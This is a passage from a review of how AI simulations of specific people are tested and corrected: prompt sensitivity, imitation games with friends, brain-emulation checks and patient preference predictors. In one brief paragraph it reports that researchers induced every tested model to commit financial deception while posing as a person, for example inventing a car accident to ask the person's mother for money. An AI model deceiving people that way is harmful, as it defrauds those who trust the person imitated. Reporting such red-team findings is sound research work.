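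### Details that should not matter

Changing the order of the facts a model is given about a person can also change its simulated answers. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo facts about 200 real survey respondents and had it answer 30 policy questions as each of them. They repeated this 100 times with the facts in different random orders. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest estimates of support were at least 10 percentage points apart. The gap was widest for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, where estimated support ranged from 21% to 41%.

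These are the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation was much smaller, about 2 points. Some of the variation may also be ordinary randomness in the model's answers, which a researcher could measure by repeating a single order 100 times. Still, a researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the most plausible result could change the estimate a lot without noticing. Averaging over many orders would remove most of this variation.

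Pohl and colleagues found a related effect in models newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Half of their participants saw each topic worded as a statement in favour, and half as a statement against. After reading the comments, people's support for a universal basic income fell by a similar amount in both groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the same people, support fell by 0.54 points with the favourable statement and 0.05 with the unfavourable one. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, while some of the other models showed no significant effect on this topic.

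The researchers assigned the wording at random, so the wording itself caused the effect. The experiments are not evidence that the pursuit of some other goal caused it, because a model trained only to match people could also be sensitive to wording.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

If prompts are so unreliable, it may be better to correct a simulation's answers than to keep rewriting its instructions. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this by using digital twins to learn how the answers to different questions are related. Suppose the twins of many doctors all sound too cautious, but those that express the most worry about home births also express the most worry about inducing labour early. If that relationship holds for real doctors, the method can use what a doctor has said about home births to predict their view on early induction, even if every twin's own answers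 are wrong.

The researchers tested the idea on 500 people's film ratings. They built each twin from the person's ratings of up to 250 films and had it rate 250 others, which gave an average between-person correlation of 0.349. Adding the person's real ratings of the other test films to the prompt raised this to 0.406, while using the same ratings to correct the twin's answers afterwards gave 0.516. The method needs no human ratings of the film being predicted, so it can also handle new questions.

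The correction requires the person's real answers to many related questions, and it carries over any false relationship the twins share. For example, Park and colleagues found that twins' attitudes follow political ideology too closely, so a correction based on those twins could make the same mistake about the real person.

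## Tests in which people try to tell the simulation from the person

Several research groups have had people chat with a simulation, or read its messages, and decide whether the messages came from the real person. They did this because a questionnaire checks a simulation one answer at a time, while someone who knows the person can also judge a whole conversation, and may sense that something is off without being able to say which answer was wrong.

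### From "a human" to "this human"

These tests are based on one that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then picks the one that seems human. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these games, each up to five minutes long. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, over the real person in 73% of its games. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games and the newer GPT-5, interrogators picked the model in 59% of games.

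GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without these instructions, interrogators picked it as the human only 36% of the time. The young person was invented, so the model could pass as human without resembling anyone in particular.

Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's test picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They would have picked a perfect copy of a human about half the time, because they couldn't have told it from the real person. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) defines a judge's advantage as |2 × accuracy − 1|, so a judge who is reliably wrong still counts as telling the two apart. The interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time, which gives an advantage of 0.46, the same as if they had been right 73% of the time. They responded to some real difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans but took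 it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people compare each player with their own idea of how humans behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted this idea better than real people did.

The same thing can happen when a model imitates a real individual. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, showed answers to questions from *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme, to a cross-section of the British public. People judged the answers a language model wrote in the panellists' names to be more authentic than the panellists' own.

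A simulation of a particular doctor has to seem like that doctor, which is harder than seeming human. Brunet treats the two standards as independent, because a system may seem human without resembling any particular person, and one that matches someone's questionnaire answers may be unconvincing in conversation.

### Judges who know the person

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether friends and strangers could tell a volunteer's own replies from simulated ones. The researchers used about ten years of the volunteer's private messages to build five simulations with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about opinions, judges saw the volunteer's reply mixed with the five simulated ones and ranked all six by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least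 three years. The other five were strangers who had only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

The friends put the real reply first more often than any simulated one. The strangers clearly preferred one of the simulations to the real replies, but the friends placed that simulation in the weakest group. When the question was whether to choose big cities or small ones, its reply leaned towards big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. The volunteer had chosen big cities and given a short reason. A stranger has no reason to prefer the blunt reply and may find the balanced one more thoughtful, while a friend can compare both with years of the volunteer's messages.

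*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that also found that knowledge of the person helps. The researchers trained GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked people to pick out Dennett's real answer from a set that included four from the model. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts on Dennett chose correctly 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, while ordinary participants did not do significantly better than chance.

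Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, built simulations of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew those people. Each participant chatted live for three minutes with one partner at a time, either the real person or a simulation, and then decided whether that partner was a human or an AI.

| Partner | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the person's messages, with a memory system | 44.4% |
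| The same model without the memory system | 42.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions, sample messages and the memory system | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, with the same | 5.4% |

A perfect copy would score only about 70% here, because participants mistook the people they knew for an AI in almost 30% of conversations. The best simulation scored 26 points lower, a gap far too large to be chance. It was also by far the smallest model in the table. GPT-4o and Claude were stronger in general, but participants recognized them as AI because they were too enthusiastic. All of these models date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

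How often participants texted the person mattered more than how close they were. Friends and even siblings struggled to tell the simulation from the person if they rarely exchanged messages. Participants did well when they asked about something current, such as a recent Super Bowl halftime show or conditions where their partner was. But those questions reveal gaps in the simulation's information rather than differences in character, so a system with access to the news could answer some of them without being any more faithful.

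### Voice and opinions

Both studies compared fine-tuning the model on a person's messages with retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged but searches the archive for relevant messages and adds them to the prompt.

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most with small talk, while retrieval helped most with questions about opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best, and friends ranked the combination above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and above fine-tuning alone in 61%. In Shi and colleagues' study, adding the memory system to the fine-tuned model raised its rating on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7. On general topics, where style matters more, the rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19. The model sometimes inserted remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

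This is probably because a person's style appears in the records far more often than any one opinion. If someone writes short messages, nearly every message shows it, so training reinforces the habit thousands of times. The same person's view of big cities might appear in only two messages out of tens of thousands, which is too few to change the model much, but a search can find both. Retrieval does less for style because a few examples in the prompt don't fully override the style the model learned as an assistant.

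A fine-tuned model can express an opinion the person doesn't hold in exactly that person's voice. Asked about films, Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned simulation briefly named mysteries and science fiction, while a retrieval version named action and fantasy in less personal phrasing. A judge who knew how the volunteer wrote but not which films they liked would favour the first answer, whether or not it was true.

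### The Personal Imitation Game

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a human can impersonate a specific person, which neither of the studies above shows. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players under aliases. One is the *target*, whom the interrogator knows, and the other is an *impersonator* pretending to be the target. The three discuss how to handle an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, because asking about last year's birthday present, for example, would immediately reveal which player is the target.

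The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew one another well. Everyone played each role once, which made 30 rounds. If the interrogator guessed correctly, the interrogator and the target won $5 each. Otherwise, the impersonator won $10. Interrogators found the target in 17 rounds, or 57%, which is not distinguishable from chance. They were still fairly confident, averaging 86% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong.

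In interviews afterwards, players mentioned writing style, personality and biographical facts. The researchers sorted these into 12 kinds of cue. Most groups relied on four: word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, how diligent the person seemed, and how outgoing they seemed. Players rarely mentioned values and preferences.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, without fine-tuning. The author supplied 434,085 messages sent and received from 2013 to 2024, the results of a personality test, a description of the author's writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system retrieved 50 relevant passages from the archive. It also paused and typed at a human speed.

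Twenty of the author's friends played in pairs, without knowing that an AI was involved. In the first round, the system took the author's place, one friend impersonated the author, and the other judged between them. The judges chose the system over the friend in 7 of 10 games. In the last round, each friend judged between the real author and the system, and 13 of the 20 chose the author. Neither result differs significantly from chance. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 said they had suspected nothing.

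The two results are hard to compare. By the last round, all the friends had read the system's messages, and half had spent a round impersonating the author. The author was also holding two conversations at once, while each copy of the system had only one.

In their comments, many friends said the mimicry was overdone, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One friend had called the player incompetent and got no response, which seemed suspicious because the real author would have pushed back. This is a difference in character, similar to the way the doctor's double agrees too readily. The prompt's instruction to stay on topic may have contributed.

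Early versions also showed that one person's records can produce very different characters. A version that retrieved only WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only messages from the dating app Tinder was aggressively flirtatious. A double built from a doctor's messages to colleagues might not talk to patients the way the doctor would, even if every message is genuine.

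### How many rounds a test needs

A result that doesn't differ from chance can mean that the simulation is very good or that the test is too small. Suppose the author's friends can pick out the author 65% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, a test of 20 rounds detects this only if they are right at least 15 times. They would score that high in only about a quarter of such tests, so the rest would miss a real difference.

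The chance of detecting a real difference is a test's *power*, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If p is the true rate of correct choices, the number of rounds needed is about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True rate of correct choices | Rounds needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

A result of 13 out of 20, or 65%, is about 2.5 times as likely if the friends' true rate is 65% as it is if they are guessing, so it is weak evidence against the system's fidelity. The 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%, which is consistent with both a system that friends can't detect and one they usually can. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge this and present the game itself as their main contribution.

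Jones and Bergen faced a similar problem, since a model passes their test if the interrogators are not paying attention. They therefore included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators chose the human over ELIZA in 77% of the five-minute games, so they could spot a large difference. The Personal Imitation Game has no such check, and its interrogators did not clearly beat chance even against human impersonators. A future version could add a deliberately poor simulation, such as one that knows only the target's name and age.

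More rounds with the same author would show more precisely how well the system imitates that author. To find out whether the method works for other people, researchers would have to simulate many of them.

### What a judge can miss

An unfaithful simulation can pass even a large test. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) explains that an interrogator might fail either because the messages contain almost no trace of their source or because the interrogator misses it. In experiments with more than 3,800 human interrogators, people found it harder to recognise replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4. But GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at recognising AI replies as an interrogator. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) also finds persistent differences between human and AI text by measuring its features instead of relying on people's impressions. Some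 differences, such as well-hidden messages, may go undetected by every available judge.

For a proposal that relies on a trusted human, the larger problem is that a simulation can sound like that person without deciding as they would. Brunet cites five experiments in which people considered moral traits more essential to someone's identity than memory. In a study of 248 people caring for patients with degenerative brain diseases, moral decline made a patient seem like a different person more than memory loss did. Yet interrogators in the Personal Imitation Game rarely considered values, and a discussion about rescuing an elephant gave them little chance to.

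A simulation can also sound right while doing something the person would never do. Shi and colleagues got every model they tested to take part in financial deception while posing as a specific person. In one example, a simulation wrote to the person's mother about a car accident that never happened and asked her to help with the medical bills. Its knowledge of the person's life made the request more believable.

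A short chat covers very few decisions. If a simulation of a doctor disagrees with the doctor in one case out of 100, a conversation about five cases has only about a 5% chance of including a disagreement. The judge can notice it only if they know what the doctor would have decided, and a friend who recognises the doctor's jokes may not know when the doctor would induce labour. A colleague would be a better judge of that, and a comparison with the doctor's own recorded decisions would be better still. Studies of questionnaire-based twins make this kind of comparison across hundreds of questions, though they don't test conversation.

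Some failures may take much longer than ten minutes to appear, such as failing to learn from mistakes, keep promises or remember an insult as a real person would. Brunet knew of no study in which judges talked to a simulation of a specific person over weeks or months to see when they detected it.

### Other people's messages

Private conversations show how someone really writes, but many of the messages in them were written by other people. The archive used in the Personal Imitation Game involved 2,949 people besides the author, and they had not explicitly agreed to its use. Only the author saw the original messages. The researchers removed names before the system used the archive, and destroyed the data after the study. Shi and colleagues instead left out messages from anyone who hadn't consented.

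Such precautions can make a simulation less faithful. Wellyanto and colleagues note that removing names can stop a system from recalling useful information, and leaving out whole conversations removes evidence of how the person treats the people in them. Concerns about other people's privacy now extend beyond research. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple messages. Critics objected that the other people in those conversations are not notified and cannot opt out.

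## Checking a simulation when the person cannot be asked

Psychologists, pollsters and friends can test a simulation by comparing its answers with the person's own. But a simulation is most useful when no such answer exists. The person may have died or fallen into a coma, the question may concern a situation nobody has faced, or the answer may require a year of reflection that nobody has time for. Imitators that ask the person for help when their models disagree don't solve this problem, because they still depend on the person's answers.

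Good scores on other questions only partly substitute for asking the person. Suppose a simulation of a doctor agrees with the doctor on all 300 cases chosen at random from a maternity ward's records. If it disagreed with the doctor in at least 1% of such cases, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. This is strong evidence about the ward's ordinary cases, but much weaker evidence about how the doctor would divide ten ventilators among thirty patients in an epidemic, because no such case could have appeared in the sample. Accuracy can drop steeply on unfamiliar questions. Ahn and colleagues' fine-tuned model accounted for more than ten times as much of the variation in experiments it had trained on as in new ones.

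### Checking the parts

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could show that a simulated brain is faithful by comparing simulated neurons and synapses with real ones, up to the scale of perhaps two interacting cortical columns (small cylinders of brain tissue, each with thousands of neurons). If these matched closely enough, people could be confident that a whole brain built from them would be faithful too. Nobody would have to know what the person would conclude after decades of thought, and the AI wouldn't have to understand the brain's higher functions or know which of them people care about. It would need only a good model of how neurons and synapses respond to their inputs, and that model might leave out enough detail to run faster than a real brain.

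If every simulated neuron responds to every possible input as the real one does, and the wiring is the same, the whole simulated brain must behave as the real one does. Inferring that the whole matches is less safe when the parts match only approximately, because a small error in one neuron changes the input to thousands of others, and the simulated brain may drift into patterns of activity that never came up when the AI tested the parts.

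One reason to avoid testing whole brains is moral. An AI searching for a faithful simulation might run millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each. Yudkowsky warns that this could amount to creating millions of people and then killing them, a kind of harm he calls *mindcrime*. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated brain would be conscious, but the more closely a simulation resembles a person, the stronger the case for treating it as one. A successful test is therefore also evidence that the test harmed someone. A failed simulation may be worse, since a brain with badly modelled serotonin could spend its ten seconds in distress. Testing two cortical columns is much less likely to harm anyone. The same worry applies to anyone who runs a faithful simulation to get an answer and then switches it off.

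The main technical objection is that small errors may share a direction, like the serotonin skew. A human brain has more than 10¹⁴ synapses. If each is off by an amount e, independent errors add up to about 10⁷e, but aligned ones add up to 10¹⁴e. Yudkowsky gives the example of an error no larger than one phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material. Heat randomly jostles any neuron by much more than this, so a tester would naturally ignore it. But if such errors throughout a brain all pushed some larger function in the same direction, the result could still differ significantly from the original.

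Testers can look for a bias shared across synapses by averaging their errors. Suppose the errors vary by about e and share a bias of 1% of e. Nobody would notice the bias in a single synapse, but the average over 100,000 synapses is typically uncertain by only about 0.3% of e, so the bias would stand out. A bias a thousand times smaller would escape this test. Over the whole brain it would still add up to 10⁹e, a hundred times the total from independent errors, and nobody knows whether a brain could tolerate that.

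Averaging also works only if the testers know what to average. Some synapses excite the next neuron and others inhibit it. If a simulation makes the exciting ones slightly too weak and the inhibiting ones slightly too strong, the errors can average to zero even though they all make the brain less active. There are many such patterns, and an AI needs some understanding of the brain's higher functions to recognise the ones that matter, but the method was supposed to work without that understanding.

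Yudkowsky feared that tests on columns would miss a problem as serious as schizophrenia, which psychiatrists diagnose from a person's behaviour and experiences, not from a few cells. The tests might catch it if the AI could also run thousands of simulated people and compare them with thousands of real brains, but the method was meant to avoid that. Christiano suggested that the simulation could also supply intermediate results, or simulated measurements of the brain, although he doubted they would help much.

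Testers may need far fewer than thousands of simulated people to find the worst faults. If a fault gives each simulated person an 80% chance of developing schizophrenia, the chance that none of five people would develop it is 0.03%. Testers could run five people and intend never to switch them off, which removes part of the moral objection. But they would have to run them long enough for the illness to appear, and five people would almost certainly not reveal a fault that raised the risk by only one percentage point.

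### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody can yet carry out this plan, even for simple animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known its wiring for about four decades. As of 2026, the most advanced simulation of the whole worm reproduces its basic movements but can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm. Researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and simulations of some of its circuits look promising. Nobody has completed a wiring diagram of a mouse brain, let alone a human one.

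Zanichelli and colleagues' report on the state of brain emulation estimates that a fairly detailed model of a human brain would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second to run at normal speed, nearly all of them for synapses. It also finds that fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically in the field.

Such estimates usually assume that synapse strengths stay fixed. A simulated brain with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories, so it couldn't spend a year thinking about anything. A simulation that can reflect also needs the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, and these are much harder to check. The methods that can see individual synapses across a large piece of brain work only on dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch the same synapses change.

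Errors in these rules could be hard to notice at first. Antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep all affect how people learn and feel without making them incoherent. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might likewise pass for the original in its first conversation but slowly become someone else. Tests on small circuits would have to run for weeks to detect this drift. No other kind of failure matters more if people want the conclusions of a long reflection.

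Emulation also creates the problem that part-by-part checking is supposed to solve, because present scanning methods destroy the brain. Nobody could question the original person after the scan, so testers would have only the answers they had recorded beforehand.

Imitators and digital twins are far closer to practical use, but their parts don't correspond to parts of the person. A language model, for example, has no component to compare with a doctor's neurons. Researchers therefore have to check these systems by examining their answers.

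### Correcting a simulation with a few real answers

A small number of real answers can correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose a medical association wants to know what share of its 10,000 members would wait before inducing labour in a certain case. It has a digital twin of every member but can ask only 100 members, chosen at random. 70% of the 10,000 twins would wait. In the sample, 55 of the doctors would wait, but 72 of their twins would. The twins' estimate is therefore 17 percentage points too high in the sample, and the corrected estimate for all members is 70 − 17 = 53%.

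Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. In general,

estimate = w × (average answer of all the twins) + average of (real answer − w × twin's answer) among the people asked

where w is the weight given to the twins. The association used a weight of 1. Because it chose the 100 doctors at random, their twins have the same average as all the twins, apart from chance. The two terms that contain w therefore cancel on average, and what remains is the true average of the doctors' answers. The twins can be far too cautious or far too agreeable without biasing the result.

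However, the correction can't add information that the twins lack. If r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, then with the best weight the twins account for a share r² of the variation among people. Since twins cost little to run, the association can measure that share's contribution to the average almost exactly. The remaining share, 1 − r², still depends on who happens to be in the sample. The variance of the estimate (the square of its typical chance error) therefore falls to 1 − r² of what it would be without the twins, as if the sample were 1/(1 − r²) times as large.

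| Correlation between people and twins | What 100 people are worth with twins, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 278 |

Peng and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.2 across their 19 studies, and Kinzinger and Hartmann's best result was close to 0.6. A poorly chosen weight can also make the estimate less precise. If the twins' answers vary as much as people's and the correlation is 0.2, a weight of 1 raises the variance by 60%, so 100 people give only as much precision as about 63 would without the twins.

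*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* applies this reasoning to 12 classic experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data. Each experiment compares two versions of a question, so the researchers subtracted each version's average before calculating the correlation. The median correlation was 0.028, at which 100 people with twins are about as informative as 100.1 people without them. The highest was 0.260, which raises that figure to 107. The twins in that experiment got the direction of the average effect wrong, but they were more useful for this purpose than in the framing experiment, where they reproduced the average effect well.

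The researchers also tested whether a study could recruit only 90% of the people it planned for and use twins to make up the difference. This requires r² to be greater than 0.1, or a correlation of about 0.32. They hid some of the real answers and tried to fill the gap with twins, 500 times for each experiment. At the studies' original sizes, the twins never made up the difference. With a planned sample of only 128, chance sometimes made the correlation look high enough, but in at most 18% of attempts for any experiment. In the experiment that reached 18%, even the apparently successful attempts reduced the variance by only about 3%, while replacing the missing people required a reduction of about 11%.

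The twins may have performed poorly because their records had little to do with the questions. The researchers therefore turned to a survey in which 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party viewed theirs. A person's party is clearly relevant to these guesses, and people overestimated the other side's hostility by 24 to 38 points on four measures. The correlations were higher than in most of the earlier experiments, but the best of six models, GPT-5.4, averaged only 0.222. Even with an ideal weight, no model reduced the variance by more than about 7%.

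The same survey gives some evidence on whether a correction carries over to new people. The researchers measured each model's errors on the survey and used them to correct its predictions for 1,387 partisans from Twin-2K-500. With real answers from 500 of the survey's respondents, the average distance between GPT-5.4's predictions and the survey's results fell from 26 points to 4. Llama 4 Scout's predictions were still 29 points away. However, nobody had asked the people from Twin-2K-500 these questions, so predictions close to the old survey's results aren't necessarily correct for them.

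Estimating the best weight from 115 real respondents made the estimates for the new population noisier than ignoring the models would have, for all six models. With Llama 4 Scout, the variance was about four times as large. Any error in the weight is multiplied by the gap between a model's predictions for the old and new populations. If both samples come from the same population, that gap is close to zero, so the error has little effect.

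Using a correction from one group on another therefore depends on the simulation making the same kind of mistake about both. A correction based on obstetricians in Shanghai could mislead people about obstetricians in London, and one based on patients who can answer questions could mislead them about patients in a coma.

The method is also useful when the simulation represents a single trusted person. If the simulation answers 10,000 questions, the person can answer 100 of them, chosen at random. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often the simulation is wrong across all 10,000, but doesn't reveal which of the other 9,900 answers are wrong. If a sampled question needs a year of thought, the person has to spend a year on it.

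### Borrowing answers from other questions and other people

Prediction-powered inference needs some real answers to the question at hand, but SYN-DIGITS needs only people's answers to other questions. It relies on how the twins' answers to different questions are related. Fan and colleagues tested it on 13 kinds of twin from Twin-2K-500, built with different models, prompts and personal records. The best version improved the correlation with people's answers for every kind of twin, by 11% to 417%.

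The larger percentages mostly reflect poor starting points. Fine-tuned twins had the lowest correlation before correction (0.058) and the highest after it (0.299). Fine-tuning had apparently taught them how the questions were related, even though their uncorrected answers were nearly useless. But a correlation of 0.299 accounts for only about 9% of the variation among people.

Fan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error disappears as the numbers of people, questions and repeated twin answers grow. Most importantly, every linear relationship between questions in the twins' average answers must also hold for people. For instance, if the twins' worry about early induction is always midway between their worry about home births and their worry about twin pregnancies, the same must be true of real doctors. The new question must also be predictable from many others rather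 than just one or two, because a single human answer contains too much noise. Nobody can directly check whether the relationships hold for people without real answers to the new question. The researchers could show only that the general patterns in people's and twins' answers overlap much more than they would by chance.

The method can also predict for a person who has answered none of the questions. Suppose a doctor has died, and the doctor's twin answers like a blend of 60% of one colleague's twin and 40% of another's. The method would blend the colleagues' real answers in the same proportions. In tests on six kinds of twin, this improved the correlation by 18% to 176% compared with the twins' own answers. But a blend of colleagues' answers can't contain an opinion that none of them holds. If designers chose to simulate the doctor for being unusually careful, the method may remove that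 quality.

A version for whole populations does carry over to new groups after some adjustment. Fan and colleagues used simulated twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants to predict how other people had answered 489 Pew survey questions and rated 500 films. They gave each twin a weight, added imaginary respondents who always choose the same option, and set the weights so that the totals matched the new group's known answers to other questions. This roughly halved the gap between the predicted and real spread of answers. None of the original twins gave *Toy Story* the top rating, although a quarter of the real viewers did. The corrected prediction included top ratings.

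The correction worked on new groups because it used those groups' own answers to other questions, so its success isn't evidence that a correction learned on one group works unchanged on another. It handles only ratings, numbers and multiple-choice answers, so it couldn't correct a simulation of a trusted person's reasons for a decision. It also can't fix twins whose answers have no relation to the people they represent.

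### Patients who can no longer speak for themselves

Doctors have long had to act on predictions about people who can't answer. When patients lose the ability to decide, a relative often decides for them. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that, under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the relative should try to choose what the patient would have chosen. Often no option is medically best, and the right choice depends on how the patient weighs survival against suffering or disability.

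Researchers would ideally compare such predictions with what patients want while incapacitated. Nobody can find that out, so most researchers ask healthy or at least competent people to imagine being incapacitated. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). Patients stated which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, such as being in a coma after a stroke and unable to breathe without a machine. The surrogates separately predicted their answers, for a total of 19,526 comparisons. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) puts surrogates' accuracy at no more than about 68% in most cases, even for close relatives.

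*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' own partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6% on people whose answers the model had not seen.

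This result is useful because doctors would otherwise ask partners. It is less convincing as evidence that the model's predictions are specific to the individual. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a rule that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 65% of the time. A model can therefore beat a partner largely by predicting what most people want, just as simple averages beat digital twins in Ahn and colleagues' comparison.

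Language models reach similar figures on a different task. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with an average accuracy of about 70% after seeing examples of a patient's other choices. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Random guesses between two treatments would be right half the time, so predictions from five examples were little better than chance.

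These "patients" may have been easier to predict than real ones. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, apparently an earlier report of the same work, describes 50 synthetic patients based on real choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. In a later abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that the figure of about 70% comes from data in which patients had similar preferences. They think it is unclear whether language models can predict individual choices when people want different things, which is when a personal prediction would be most valuable.

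Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a more personal approach: training a language model on the patient's own writing and other records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the records contain evidence of what the patient would want, doctors and relatives can read it for themselves, with its full context. Without such evidence, the paper argues, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but one based at best on what similar people want.

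The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second, because a patient's attitude to dependence might show only in small ways across thousands of messages, which no relative has time to read. But a model could find those messages and show them to the family without predicting anything, which would avoid the risk of an invented answer. The second half is hard to escape because digital twins fall back on typical answers when their records don't help, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone that this has happened.

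### Today's answer and a later one

A system may correctly predict what a person now thinks they would want in a future illness, but not what they will want once they are ill. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, most patients keep the same preferences about end-of-life care over time and as their health changes, but roughly 30% change them in unpredictable ways.

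Predictions of a patient's wishes could become much less accurate by the time they matter. Suppose 30% of patients reverse a yes-or-no wish by then, and nobody can predict which ones. Even a perfect prediction of today's wishes would be right only 70% of the time later. A predictor with 70.6% accuracy today would later be right about 58% of the time, if its errors are unrelated to who changes their mind. Relatives face the same limit, so this doesn't show that they would predict better.

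People could also train a simulation while they are still able to correct it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in four workshops trained a prototype AI to represent them in decisions about their future care. The researchers studied how the participants coped and which features they asked for. But people's wishes may still change after they lose the capacity to make decisions, when they can no longer correct the simulation.

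Hospitals can't easily check predictions of later wishes by observing real patients. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (Belanger, 2025) reported that no hospital had yet used such a system. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was developing models at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, but he can check a model's prediction only if the patient survives and confirms it. Patients who recover are not a random sample of those who lost capacity, so a correction based on their answers would not meet the sampling requirement of prediction-powered inference. Recovery may also change what patients remember wanting.

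The patient studies test how well a stated wish can be predicted, not what someone would conclude after long reflection. Pohl and colleagues' experiment on changing one's mind is closer, but its participants read only three comments on each topic. In a more direct test, twins would predict what their people will think about a hard question after studying it for a month, and researchers would keep the predictions hidden until the month was over. Researchers would also need to record each person's opinion at the start, because twins could score well by predicting that nobody changes their mind. If 80 out of 100 people kept their original opinion, the twins' accuracy on the other 20 would be the informative result.
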